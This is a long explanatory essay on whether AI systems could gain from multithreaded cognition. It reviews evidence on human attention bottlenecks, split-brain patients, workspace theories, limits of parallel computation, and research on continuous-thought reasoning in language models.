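In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tests about the physical world, such as finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools, the children and the chimpanzees both got 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On social tests, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a pointing finger, the children got 74% right, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%.

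A child of that age has a brain more than twice as heavy as an adult chimpanzee's, so if bigger brains made animals better at everything, the children should have done better on both the physical and the social tests. The result suggests that humans start out with a special talent for learning from other people. However, the testers were human, which may have made the social tests easier for the children, and a few years later the children would have been far ahead on the physical tests too.

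The anthropologist Joseph Henrich builds a general theory on this talent in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which a commenter summarises in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum thread about what the comparison implies for AI. Humans copy one another well enough that useful tricks accumulate over generations, so each person starts with far more than they could have worked out alone. Most people can learn arithmetic with Arabic numerals, but few could have invented them. Culture then changed human bodies, as processed food allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains, which made more culture possible. Stranded European explorers, despite their big brains, often died in places where the locals lived comfortably, because they lacked local knowledge. Some isolated groups that became too small forgot how to make complex things like boats.

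Another commenter in the thread goes further and says that individual humans and chimpanzees are about equally intelligent, and that imitation makes all the difference. This seems wrong, because a mind has to be able to absorb human culture to benefit from it. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught some of them more than a hundred signs, but none came close to talking like a four-year-old.

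### Language as a step that happens once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding names two things that humans have and chimpanzees lack entirely: symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have no physics, while ours predicts the motions of the planets. A superintelligence could make those predictions more accurate, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no theories to having some. Vinding therefore thinks we could understand a good deal about a superintelligence, whereas chimpanzees understand almost nothing about science or politics.

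Some linguists also think language was entirely new. They argue that humans have a recursive procedure that can build an unlimited number of sentences, and that a monkey with more memory would still lack it. Read describes an experiment in which small monkeys called cotton-top tamarins learned sound patterns that a finite state machine could produce but failed to learn patterns with nested phrases. The monkeys may lack the procedure, or, as Read suggests, they may lack the memory to run it, since an animal that loses track of the first phrase can't return to it after the second.

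Vinding is right that language can't be invented for the first time twice, but that doesn't rule out new zero-to-one steps. Writing was one, and it came long after speech. Before writing existed, someone could have argued just as well that the big step, language, had already happened.

Vinding also uses chess to argue that there is less room for improvement beyond human ability than people think. Beginners have a rating of about 300 and the best human reached 2,882, while estimates put perfect play at only about 3,600. He admits that chess is a limited example. It is especially doubtful here because no player can do better than perfect play, and there is no similar limit on how much mathematics someone can discover.

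### What would each account predict for an AI?

If humans became different by crossing a threshold in neurons or working memory, an AI with far more memory might cross another one. We couldn't tell from the evidence where the next threshold is, or whether it exists. The step from two items to three may even have been the last of its kind. The nineteenth-century logician Charles Peirce argued that relations among four or more things break down into relations among three, but that some relations among three don't break down into pairs. Selling a horse, for example, involves a seller, a buyer, a horse and some money, but it consists of two acts of giving, each with a giver, a receiver and a gift. Logicians still argue about whether all relations among three can be reduced to pairs. If Peirce was right, though, a mind that can handle three things at once can build larger relations in stages,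 and more memory would mostly save it time.

If language and culture made the difference, an AI already has both, because people trained it on human writing. Adding more threads would then be like making a society larger or faster. That could matter a lot in practice, but the AI would be doing more of what human societies already do. The cultural account also has thresholds, though. If a group needs a certain number of people to keep making boats, some kinds of knowledge may need more minds, or closer communication between them, than humanity has ever had. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* mentions one candidate, expertise in every field at once.

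The evidence doesn't settle which account is right, mainly because the supposed causes arrived together and reinforced one another. Better memory makes language easier to learn, and language improves memory by giving people something to rehearse silently. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes brain evolution as a set of cycles that reinforce each other, some within a single life and others across generations. Researchers also disagree about which account a given result supports. Herrmann's team took their tests as evidence for cultural learning, while Manrique and colleagues list the same tests as evidence about working memory.

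A species with our brain and no language, or with language and a chimpanzee's working memory, would help separate the causes. Neanderthals might have been informative, but they left only bones, tools and some DNA, so we can't test their memory.

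## How much of human thought already runs in parallel?

Human thought already runs partly in parallel. Someone who walks down a busy street while talking to a friend keeps her balance, steers around lampposts, recognises faces and builds sentences, all at once. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) describes how parallel vision is. Each eye sends about a million signals to the brain, each based on one small part of the image. About 10,000 modules in the visual cortex, with roughly 100,000 neurons each, then work on separate patches of the scene.

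Memory search must be largely parallel too, because people recognise an old classmate much faster than slow neurons could check thousands of faces one by one.

Deliberate thinking, by contrast, seems to follow one line at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that we can pick out one conversation at a noisy party but can't follow all of them. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one at a time, though a player who could examine them all at once would have a large advantage. People sometimes solve a problem after putting it aside, perhaps because a second line of reasoning continued without their noticing. But rest or forgetting a bad approach could also explain this.

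### Two easy tasks at once

The standard experiment on this limit uses two tasks that are easy on their own. A person hears a tone and presses one key if it is low and another if it is high. Then a light comes on, and the person uses the other hand to press one key for red and another for green. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the light and measures how long each response takes.

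When the gap between the tone and the light is long, people respond to each as fast as they would to it alone. As the gap shrinks, the response to the tone usually stays about as fast, but the response to the light slows. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* puts the delay at several hundred milliseconds. Psychologists call this effect the psychological refractory period, by analogy with the short time when a nerve cell that has just fired can't fire again.

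The psychologist Harold Pashler attributed the delay to a bottleneck. *The effect of task order predictability in audio-visual dual task performance* describes the three stages into which such accounts divide a task: perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response, and making the movement. The first and third stages of one task can overlap with any stage of the other, but the brain can choose only one response at a time.

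Suppose that in both tasks perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 200 and moving takes 100, so each task alone takes 400. If the tone and the light come together, the person has perceived the light after 100 milliseconds but is busy choosing a response to the tone until 300. Choosing a response to the light then takes until 500, and the key press comes at 600, 200 milliseconds later than if the light had come alone. If the light comes 100 milliseconds after the tone, the wait is only 100 milliseconds, and with a gap of 200 or more there is no wait.

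This account predicts that if the light is so faint that it takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive, the response to it won't be delayed when the two tasks start together, because the extra time falls within the wait. Anything that changes the time needed to choose should still have its full effect. Pashler and James Johnston found roughly this pattern in *Chronometric evidence for central postponement in temporally overlapping tasks* (1989). A fainter second stimulus slowed people much less at short gaps than at long ones, while repeating a stimulus, which mostly makes the choice quicker, helped about equally at every gap.

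Pashler's account describes where the delay occurs, but it doesn't explain why choosing is the stage that can't overlap. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that hundreds of studies have assigned effects to one stage or another, but that researchers haven't tried to find the mechanism. Choosing may not be the only bottleneck, since interference can also occur in tasks that involve no choice of response.

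### Can practice remove the bottleneck?

In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001), Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported that some people can learn to do two tasks together with almost no delay. Participants pressed a key to show where a disc had appeared and said "one", "two" or "three" to report the pitch of a tone. The disc and tone came at the same moment, and participants were told to treat both tasks as equally important, whereas people in many earlier experiments were told to respond to one stimulus first. After about five sessions of practice, participants were nearly as fast at both tasks together as at each one alone.

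If that is right, the bottleneck may be a strategy. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes the disagreement between theories that the brain can't choose two responses at once and theories that people decide to handle the tasks one at a time.

Defenders of the bottleneck replied that it might still exist but no longer cause delays. A shop with one till has no queue if customers pay quickly and arrive at different times. Practice makes the choices much shorter, and a person may finish choosing a key before the slower tone task requires a choice. Eric Ruthruff and colleagues (2003) called this a "latent" bottleneck in *Vanishing dual-task interference after practice*. Eliot Hazeltine and colleagues had already tested the idea by shifting the two stimuli slightly in time, so that the choices should sometimes overlap, and still found only very small delays.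 John Anderson and colleagues then reproduced those delays in a computer model that kept the bottleneck. The delays were small because the practised choices in the model were so short.

The debate therefore doesn't settle whether practice can remove the bottleneck. Even if it can, the evidence comes from people pressing keys and naming tones, which takes hardly any thought after a few thousand attempts. An experienced driver can talk at the wheel because driving no longer takes her much thought, but she will probably stop talking if the traffic becomes dangerous. Neither case shows anyone following two unfamiliar arguments at once.

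### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister tried to measure how fast people think and act, in bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They counted only the choices that affect the outcome of a task.

A very good typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information on average, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Typists are far slower with random letters, which shows that they depend on this predictability.

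People memorise things at similar rates, so finger speed isn't the main obstacle. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a champion who solved one blindfolded looked at it for 5.5 seconds first, so he took in about 12 bits a second. The world record for memorising a shuffled deck of cards is about 18 bits a second, and the record for a string of ones and zeros is about 5. Zheng and Meister's figures for reading and recognising objects are higher, mostly between 28 and 50, so ten bits a second is a rough average.

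The senses take in far more. A single cone cell, the type we use to see colour, can transmit about 270 bits a second. Each eye has about six million of them, so the cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The ratio of what the senses take in to what people do with it is therefore around 100 million to one.

The low figure depends on what counts as part of the task. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the typist's rate. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a much higher rate. He accepted their argument for conscious tasks. Zheng and Meister say they can't define a rate for activities such as dancing and dreaming.

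The estimate is also weak evidence of how many lines of thought someone has. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing one of 30 legal moves produces about five bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A computer that examined a billion positions in those ten minutes would produce the same five bits. Since slow output is compatible with a lot of parallel thinking, experiments with two tasks and observations of how people reason are better evidence for a single thread.

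### Two halves of one brain

Split-brain patients come closest to having two threads of thought. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut their corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half processes the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half controls speech.

Steven Luck and colleagues (1989), in *Independent hemispheric attentional systems mediate visual search in split-brain patients*, asked split-brain patients and healthy people to look for a target among similar items. Healthy people scanned a display no faster when the items were spread over both sides than when they were all on one side. The patients scanned two-sided displays faster than one-sided ones, and faster than healthy people scanned two-sided displays, as if each half of the brain was running its own search.

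Elizabeth Franz and colleagues (1996), in *Dissociation of spatial and temporal coupling in the bimanual movements of callosotomy patients*, had people draw a different shape with each hand. Most people find this hard because the two shapes distort each other. Callosotomy patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres, drew the shapes without this interference. But their hands still moved in time with each other, so the two processes were only partly separate.

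These patients' extra independence has a drawback. Most can't say whether an object on the left is the same as one on the right, although they can easily compare two objects on the same side. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't say why. In another experiment, Joe named a number shown on his left by guessing aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the number was higher or lower. The two halves of his brain may have been communicating through speech and gesture, as two people would, or he may have known the number all along and only had trouble saying it.

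Multithreaded cognition requires threads to share what they find, because searching two places at once is of limited use to a mind that can't compare the results. The operation makes that sharing harder.

The patients' minds are also less divided than textbooks often suggest. De Haan and colleagues report that patients can indicate, with either hand or in words, whether and where a light has flashed anywhere in view. They can judge whether two lines on opposite sides would meet if extended. Outside the laboratory they behave normally and say they feel unchanged. Connections deeper in the brain may carry some information between the halves, each half may have some control over both arms, and each half may learn to use tiny eye or face movements produced by the other as cues.

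The bottleneck may remain even after surgeons cut the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. Pashler and colleagues (1994), in *Sequential operation of disconnected cerebral hemispheres in split-brain patients*, gave each half its own task and found that the second response still came late. Hazeltine and colleagues (2008) reached a different conclusion in *Parallel response selection after callosotomy*, so the question is still open.

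It is also unclear whether a split brain has one conscious mind or two. De Haan and colleagues say there isn't enough evidence to decide, and that the answer might lie somewhere in between. They suggest asking both halves to make a free choice and using brain imaging to read each half's answer separately. Two independent minds should often choose differently. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) argues that the conscious mind only appears unified, but this is a theoretical proposal, not the result of such a test.

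### Why is there a bottleneck?

An AI could easily get past the human limit of thinking about one thing at a time if that limit is an accident of biology, but not if it applies to every agent.

A shortage of neurons seems an unlikely explanation. Zheng and Meister mention a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many findings about simple decisions in monkeys, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly can fly, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the front part of the human cortex has about 5,000 times as many. But following an argument is much harder than making a simple decision, and nobody knows how many neurons it takes.

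Another explanation is evolutionary. The first animals with brains probably used them to move towards food and away from danger. An animal is in only one place and has to pick one direction, so it needs to solve only one navigation problem at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that human thought reuses this machinery. Memory champions, for instance, often remember a list by imagining a walk through a familiar place and leaving each item somewhere along the route. If this is correct, our single train of thought is a historical accident. But this explanation doesn't cover how the brain enforces the limit, or why evolution never removed it.

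An agent with one body has to settle on one action, since it can't turn left and right at the same time. This might explain a bottleneck at the end of deliberation, but not during it. A chess program can examine different lines of play on hundreds of processors and then make a single move. An AI may not even need to settle on one action, because it can send different messages to a thousand people at once.

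Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen offer a more general reason in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021). A mind learns faster if it uses the same internal representations for many tasks. Someone who already understands colours well can quickly learn to sort flowers or mix paint. But if the same neurons represent the colour of a flower and the colour of a paint, thinking about both at once could corrupt both, so it is better to take turns. On this view, the bottleneck is a consequence of flexible learning, and an artificial neural network would have it too. However, engineers could run a second copy of the whole network with its own representations, which brains can't do. The copies would then have to exchange results, which brings back the problem of communication.

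### A shared workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, explains how the brain can process information in parallel and still have a single train of thought. The brain has many specialised processors that work side by side, mostly without access to each other's results. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it. The workspace is small, so information competes for a place in it.

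Human thought is a little like a company with hundreds of offices and one small noticeboard. The offices can all work at the same time, but a project that needs several of them can advance only as fast as they can post notices. A bigger board might help, unless it holds so many notices that people miss the important ones.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported finding something similar in a language model. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they worked out which change to the hidden state would, on average, make Claude more likely to write that token, immediately or later. They could then list the words that Claude was ready to use in a given hidden state, including many that it never wrote. Usually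 no more than about 25 were meaningfully active at once.

These words both predicted and influenced Claude's output. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared on the list just before Claude named it. When they swapped the pattern for "soccer" with the pattern for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. They also separated Claude's representations of various concepts into a part made up of these word patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's moved the new concept into Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so only 5% of the time.

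In another test, Claude had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. As it copied the word "crookedly", "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. With the workspace suppressed, Claude could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Humans have a somewhat similar division between automatic skills and deliberate thought.

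Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has the theory's whole architecture. Claude has no obviously separate processors for different kinds of input. In the brain, signals travel in loops, while the sharing they found in Claude happens during a single pass through the layers. They also couldn't tell whether ideas compete for entry to the workspace as sharply as they seem to in the brain. Their main method only detects concepts that correspond to a single token, and they think it gives an incomplete picture of the workspace. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example of the method on an openly available model, adds that the result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

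The finding is some evidence that a small shared workspace helps with reasoning and isn't just a quirk of brains. But Claude learned from human writing and produces one token at a time, so its workspace may be made of words because it was trained to produce them. The researchers also started by looking for things Claude could say, so their method would miss a workspace whose contents had no names.

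Even if the workspace is small, Claude has many of them. A prompt of 10,000 tokens gives it 10,000 hidden states, and different words can be active in each. But none of these is a train of deliberate thought, because an ordinary model still has to write out any long reasoning one token at a time.

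## What can many threads do that one thread cannot?

A mind that deliberates about one thing at a time can still keep several trains of thought going by switching between them. Someone might work on a chess problem for a minute, write down her progress, spend a minute on a crossword and then go back to the chess. A computer with one processor also takes turns, but it switches many times a second, so it seems to play music and load a web page at once.

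In principle, one thread can compute anything that many threads can. Suppose a machine runs n threads and finishes a task after T steps. One processor can do the first step of every thread, then the second step of every thread, and so on, passing results between the threads at the same points. It gets the same answer after n × T steps, plus time for switching, as long as it has enough memory to store every thread's work.

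This also means that n threads can be at most n times as fast as the best single thread. If they were faster, a single thread could imitate them and beat its own best time. The speedup can look larger when the single thread used for comparison searches in a poor order. Suppose two threads search a list of a million names, one from the start and one from the middle, and the right name is the first in the second half. They find it in one step, while one thread that starts at the top needs 500,001. But one thread that alternated between the halves would need only two, so most of the advantage comes from the order of search. In practice, n computers are occasionally more than n times as fast as one, but that is because they also have n times as much fast memory.

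### Data that won't wait

Selim Akl, a computer scientist at Queen's University in Canada, argued that one processor cannot always do the work of many. In "Three Counterexamples to Dispel the Myth of the Universal Computer" (2006), he described tasks whose data change during the computation. Suppose a thousand dials each show a number that changes unpredictably every second, and the task is to use all the numbers they show at noon. A processor that reads one dial a second gets only one of those numbers, while a thousand processors get them all. In another example, measuring one part of a physical system disturbs the other parts, so all the parts have to be measured at once. A machine with a thousand processors would still fail if there were 1,001 dials. Akl concluded that no machine with a fixed number of operations per second is universal.

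His examples work, but they depend on getting data from the world in time. If someone photographs all the dials at noon, one processor can go through the photograph slowly and calculate everything the thousand processors could. Turing's theory assumes that the input is written on the tape and stays there. Egan made the same exception when he compared his old Amiga with his new iMac. Timing would matter a lot to an AI that had to control a thousand vehicles, but reacting in time wouldn't let it think anything a slower mind couldn't.

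### How much time can threads save?

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that as a task is split among more threads, the part that can't be divided soon takes up most of the time. Sotala gives the speedup as 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n), where n is the number of threads and f is the fraction of the work they can share.

Suppose a project takes one thread 100 hours. Threads can divide 95 hours of that work among themselves, but the other five hours consist of steps that must follow one another. Ten threads finish in 14.5 hours, which is 6.9 times as fast. A thousand threads finish in about 5.1 hours, or 19.6 times as fast. No number of threads can finish in less than five hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed 20 times.

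John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, and that the extra work is mostly in the part they can divide. If the serial part still takes five hours, a thousand threads can do 95,000 hours' worth of divisible work in the other 95 hours. One thread would need 95,005 hours for the same project, so the thousand threads are about 950 times as fast. A mind with a thousand threads might therefore finish an existing project in about a twentieth of the time, or do a project about 950 times as large in the original time.

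Gustafson's reply depends on the serial part staying the same size, but sometimes it grows. If meteorologists make the grid of a weather model twice as fine in every direction, the model has eight times as many cells, which extra processors can share. But its time steps also have to be about half as long, so it has to run about twice as many of them, one after another.

In a book excerpt that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom argues that the brain already supports parallel pattern matching well, but could do many cognitive tasks far more efficiently if it also had fast serial processing. He adds that many of the most useful algorithms are hard to split into parts that run in parallel. On this view, a digital mind might gain more from thinking quickly along one line than from thinking along many.

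### Looking further ahead

Threads can divide up a search by each exploring different possibilities, but even a million threads can look only a few steps further ahead than one, because the number of possibilities grows very quickly. Suppose there are ten options at every step of a problem. Looking one step ahead means examining ten positions, two steps means a hundred, and six steps means a million. If one thread has time to look eight steps ahead, a million threads can look 14 steps ahead in the same time, since each can start from a different position six steps away. A billion threads can look only 17 steps ahead.

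Searching six steps ahead can be decisive, as when a million threads open a lock with a six-digit code by trying one code each. But knowing which options to ignore usually helps more. A thread that can examine a million positions can search six steps ahead if it considers all ten options at each step, and about 20 steps ahead if it can pick out the two worth considering. Without that judgement, a mind would need a hundred trillion such threads to search 20 steps ahead. Threads can improve each other's judgement a little by sharing what they find. If one discovers why a whole class of moves fails, the others can skip it.

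A commenter in *Superintelligence 5* thought that science shows how little extra minds can achieve. He counted significant advances in several published lists and found about as many per year in 2000 as in 1800, although he guessed that the number of scientists had grown between a thousandfold and ten thousandfold. Another commenter replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. His own first experiment on graphene was simple, and each later one was much harder. The first commenter hadn't published his data, and his lists may undercount recent work. But if the second is right, science is a bit like the search with ten options, where each further step takes many times as much work as the last.

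### Problems that resist division

For some problems, even an enormous number of threads seems to help very little. Computer scientists call a problem "P-complete" if one thread can solve it in a reasonable time and it is among the hardest such problems to divide. If anyone could solve one P-complete problem very quickly by splitting it among a reasonable number of threads, they could do the same for every problem that one thread can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

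*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard example, the circuit value problem. You get a diagram of connected logic gates and the signals that go in, and have to work out what signal comes out. The obvious method is to work through the gates one after another, because each depends on the results of earlier ones, and no one knows a general shortcut. Another example is Rule 110, which starts with a row of black and white cells and uses eight simple rules to produce each new row from the one above. Finding the colour of a cell in the millionth row seems to require working through most of the rows above it. Predicting the paths of many colliding balls is similarly hard, because colliding billiard balls can in theory act as a computer.

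Threads can replace serial steps if there are an enormous number of them. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps, and the result of each is a number with 20 digits. While one thread works through the first 500 steps, 10^20 others could each start step 501 from a different possible result of step 500. When the first half is finished, the thread that started from the right number will have finished the second half, so the whole calculation takes half the time.

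Other tasks that look serial can be divided among threads. Suppose you want to know whether you can get from one airport to another in at most 1,024 flights. You could follow the flights one at a time. But threads could instead start with the pairs of airports that have a direct flight and combine them to find every pair connected by at most two flights, then combine those to find every pair connected by at most four. Each round doubles the limit, so ten rounds are enough to reach 1,024. So it is risky to assume that a kind of thinking can't be divided just because people do it one step at a time.

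### How many steps fit into one pass?

In a single pass through its layers, a language model does many computations side by side but few in sequence. "The Parallelism Tradeoff" (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a circuit of simple logic gates can do anything that a transformer, the standard design for language models, does in one pass. The circuit may need more gates for a longer prompt, but its longest chain of gates stays the same length. The proof assumes that the model stores its numbers with limited precision, as real models do. If dividing the work really can't greatly speed up P-complete problems, no transformer can solve the circuit value problem in one pass for diagrams of every size, however many tokens it processes side by side.

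Written reasoning can remove this limit, because the model reads each token it has written and can start the next pass from there. In "The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought" (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show that the written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a slightly modified transformer can imitate any finite state machine, which a single pass probably can't. If the number can grow as any polynomial in the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that one thread can solve in polynomial time, including the P-complete ones.

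Running a model for more rounds doesn't always add depth. Liu and colleagues proved that a diffusion model, which starts from noise and repeatedly refines its answer, gains only a fixed amount of serial computation even from unlimited rounds. An ideally trained model gets close to its final answer after a fixed number of rounds. The proof doesn't apply if the answer becomes more complex as the problem grows, so it may not cover a model like DiffusionGemma when it drafts a long chain of reasoning.

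In their "serial scaling hypothesis", Liu and colleagues propose that progress on many important problems requires more steps in sequence, and that more parallel computation won't be enough. These problems include reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems change. In one experiment they cite, a network with eight narrow layers controlled a simulated humanoid body better than one with four layers that were 16 times as wide. They also cite results in which one long chain of reasoning beat a vote among several shorter chains that together used the same number of tokens.

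The vote is a poor test of multithreaded cognition because the voters don't exchange anything while they think. The theory behind the hypothesis also concerns the hardest cases of problems whose size has no limit. Liu and colleagues class mathematical questions as inherently serial because solving a school problem resembles working through a circuit, but most school problems take only a few steps. Liu's team accepts that threads may solve most practical cases, or get close enough to the right answer.

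### Many paths in one thought

Written reasoning adds depth, but the model has to settle on one token at each step. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A model using Coconut feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of picking a token. Hao and colleagues suggested that this "continuous thought" could keep several possible next steps open at once.

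*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can follow many paths at once in a task called graph reachability, which consists of following one-way links between points called nodes. Suppose A links to B and C, B links to D, C links to E and F, and E links to G. The question is whether A leads to G or to another node, H. A model that reasons in text might go from A to B to D, reach a dead end and have to go back and try C. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts can follow both branches at the same time. Its first thought stands for A, B and C together, its second adds D, E and F, and its third adds G.

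The construction needs only two layers. Each node has its own vector, a list of numbers, at right angles to all the others so that they don't interfere. A thought is the sum of the vectors for all the nodes reached so far, scaled to a standard length. The first layer labels each link with its start and end. In the second layer, the thought acts as a query that matches every link whose start is already in the sum, and attention adds the ends of those links. A filter then removes faint traces of other nodes and gives the remaining ones equal weight. To answer, the model compares its last thought with the two candidates and chooses the one with the stronger signal.

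The number of thoughts this takes depends on the graph's diameter, the number of links on the shortest route between the two nodes furthest apart. In a graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of ten, ten thoughts are enough. With text, the best known method for a model with a fixed number of layers takes a number of tokens that grows with the square of the number of nodes, which would be on the order of a million here. But Zhu and colleagues didn't prove that text needs that many, and they left the minimum as an open question.

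Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that, whatever the model writes, the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of links if each token can pass only a fixed amount of information from earlier to later text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did use tokens roughly in proportion to the number of links, and it made many more mistakes when they gave it too few. Continuous thoughts can avoid this limit because a wider thought carries more information.

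The same contrast holds for other calculations. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, showed that text reasoning can work through a calculation in a number of steps proportional to its size, while reasoning in hidden states can do it in a number proportional to its serial depth. Adding 1,024 numbers, for example, takes 1,023 additions, but they can be done in ten parallel rounds. They also proved, under standard assumptions, that text reasoning can't always match this smaller number of steps. Text did better at estimating how many solutions a problem has, because a model that picks tokens at random can sample possible solutions. The hidden-state models in their comparison made no random choices, so this advantage comes from randomness rather than from the use of words.

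This speed requires wide hidden states, meaning ones that hold many numbers. Xu and Sato compare the width of a hidden state to the number of processors in a parallel computer, and in Zhu and colleagues' construction each thought needs at least as many numbers as there are nodes. If each node leads to ten new ones, six steps reach more than a million nodes. QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, has only 5,120 numbers in each hidden state, enough for three steps. Representing the nodes with lists of numbers that are only nearly at right angles to one another would make room for more nodes but add some noise.

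Superposition saves much more space when paths rejoin. If a graph has 20 stages of two nodes each, and each node links to both nodes in the next stage, there are about a million routes from one end to the other but only 40 nodes. A thought with 40 numbers can therefore cover every route. However, a single thread that kept track of the nodes it had visited would also need to visit only 40.

Superposition also doesn't shorten a long chain. If 1,000 nodes are linked in a single line, the diameter is 999, and Zhu and colleagues' method has to follow one link at a time. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a similar model that answers questions about routes with N links almost perfectly after N steps, but does no better than guessing after N − 1. Its designers forced this result by letting the model move only one link per step. Methods like the one for the airports can be quicker, but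 they need even more width.

The parallel paths in a continuous thought are very simple compared with human trains of thought. Each path performs the same step, following a link, and the thought records which nodes the model has reached but not how it got there. Zhu and colleagues proved that one state can hold many places in a search, which is impressive but much less than multithreaded cognition.

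### Do trained models search this way?

Training might not find suitable numbers even when a proof shows that they exist, so Zhu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on puzzles. The models had to use invented facts, such as "every wug is a blicket", to work out whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A two-layer model with continuous thoughts solved nearly all of the puzzles. With written reasoning, a two-layer model solved about 75% and a 12-layer model solved 83%. Guessing would solve 50%.

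The continuous thoughts did resemble sums of the nodes the model could have reached, even though the training examples showed only one correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a mathematical study of a simplified model, offers an explanation. During training, the model's preference for links it can follow stays bounded, so it keeps exploring several branches instead of committing to one.

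Models that first learned from ordinary text can do almost as well without continuous thoughts. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) further trained GPT-2 and three other small models of this kind to use continuous thoughts, then removed the thoughts. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. GPT-2 solved 99% of the puzzles either way, so it must have been finding the answers directly from the question. When they removed the thoughts from a two-layer model trained from scratch, its accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 13.8%.

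Width also mattered, as the theory predicts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models of about 15 million parameters each from scratch. One with two layers and 768 numbers per hidden state got 96% of the answers right, while one with 12 layers and 320 numbers got 72%.

Shortcuts were common in other tests too. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) finds that a fine-tuned Coconut model settles on its final answer early and doesn't explore several paths. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares four training methods and finds that a hidden state can hold several candidates, but that the models drop some of them before exploring them properly. Methods that tie each hidden state closely to a written step make shortcuts rarer but leave less room for alternatives.

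Better puzzles and training may help. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) uses a version of graph reachability designed to control for shortcuts and trains continuous thoughts on final answers alone, starting with easier graphs. So the failures of fine-tuned Coconut models don't show that pretrained models could never learn to search in parallel.

Another method, Soft Thinking, needs no extra training and gives the model a blend of candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that QwQ-32B processed these blends almost exactly as if it had received only the most likely token. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, tried blends such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked the model for the blend's colour. The model gave "red" a probability of 99.5%, rather than the 50% that would have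 matched the proportions. Larger models generally kept the proportions less well than smaller ones, and trained models did worse than untrained ones of the same design.

Backour also showed that a blend can collapse even if the layers preserve it perfectly, because turning the model's scores into probabilities distorts the proportions at every step. In a simplified case with two options, the result depends on a number he calls the coupling, which measures how differently the options would make the model continue. With a coupling of four, a blend of 60% to 40% becomes 69% to 31%, then 82% to 18%, and after four steps 97% to 3%. With a coupling of one, the same blend becomes 55% to 45%, then about 52% to 48%, and soon it is so close to even that the model loses track of which option was ahead. The change from one outcome to the other happens at a coupling of two, and the pretrained models he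 measured were mostly above that. Coconut avoids this problem because it feeds back the hidden state without converting it into probabilities.

Even perfectly preserved blends might not be very useful. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that many of QwQ-32B's blends combined punctuation marks, or words with unrelated meanings. A blend of a round bracket and a curly one, for example, doesn't represent two ways to prove a theorem. The researchers suggest that useful parallel exploration would have to combine whole strategies, which none of these experiments tested.

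## What would a larger working memory make possible?

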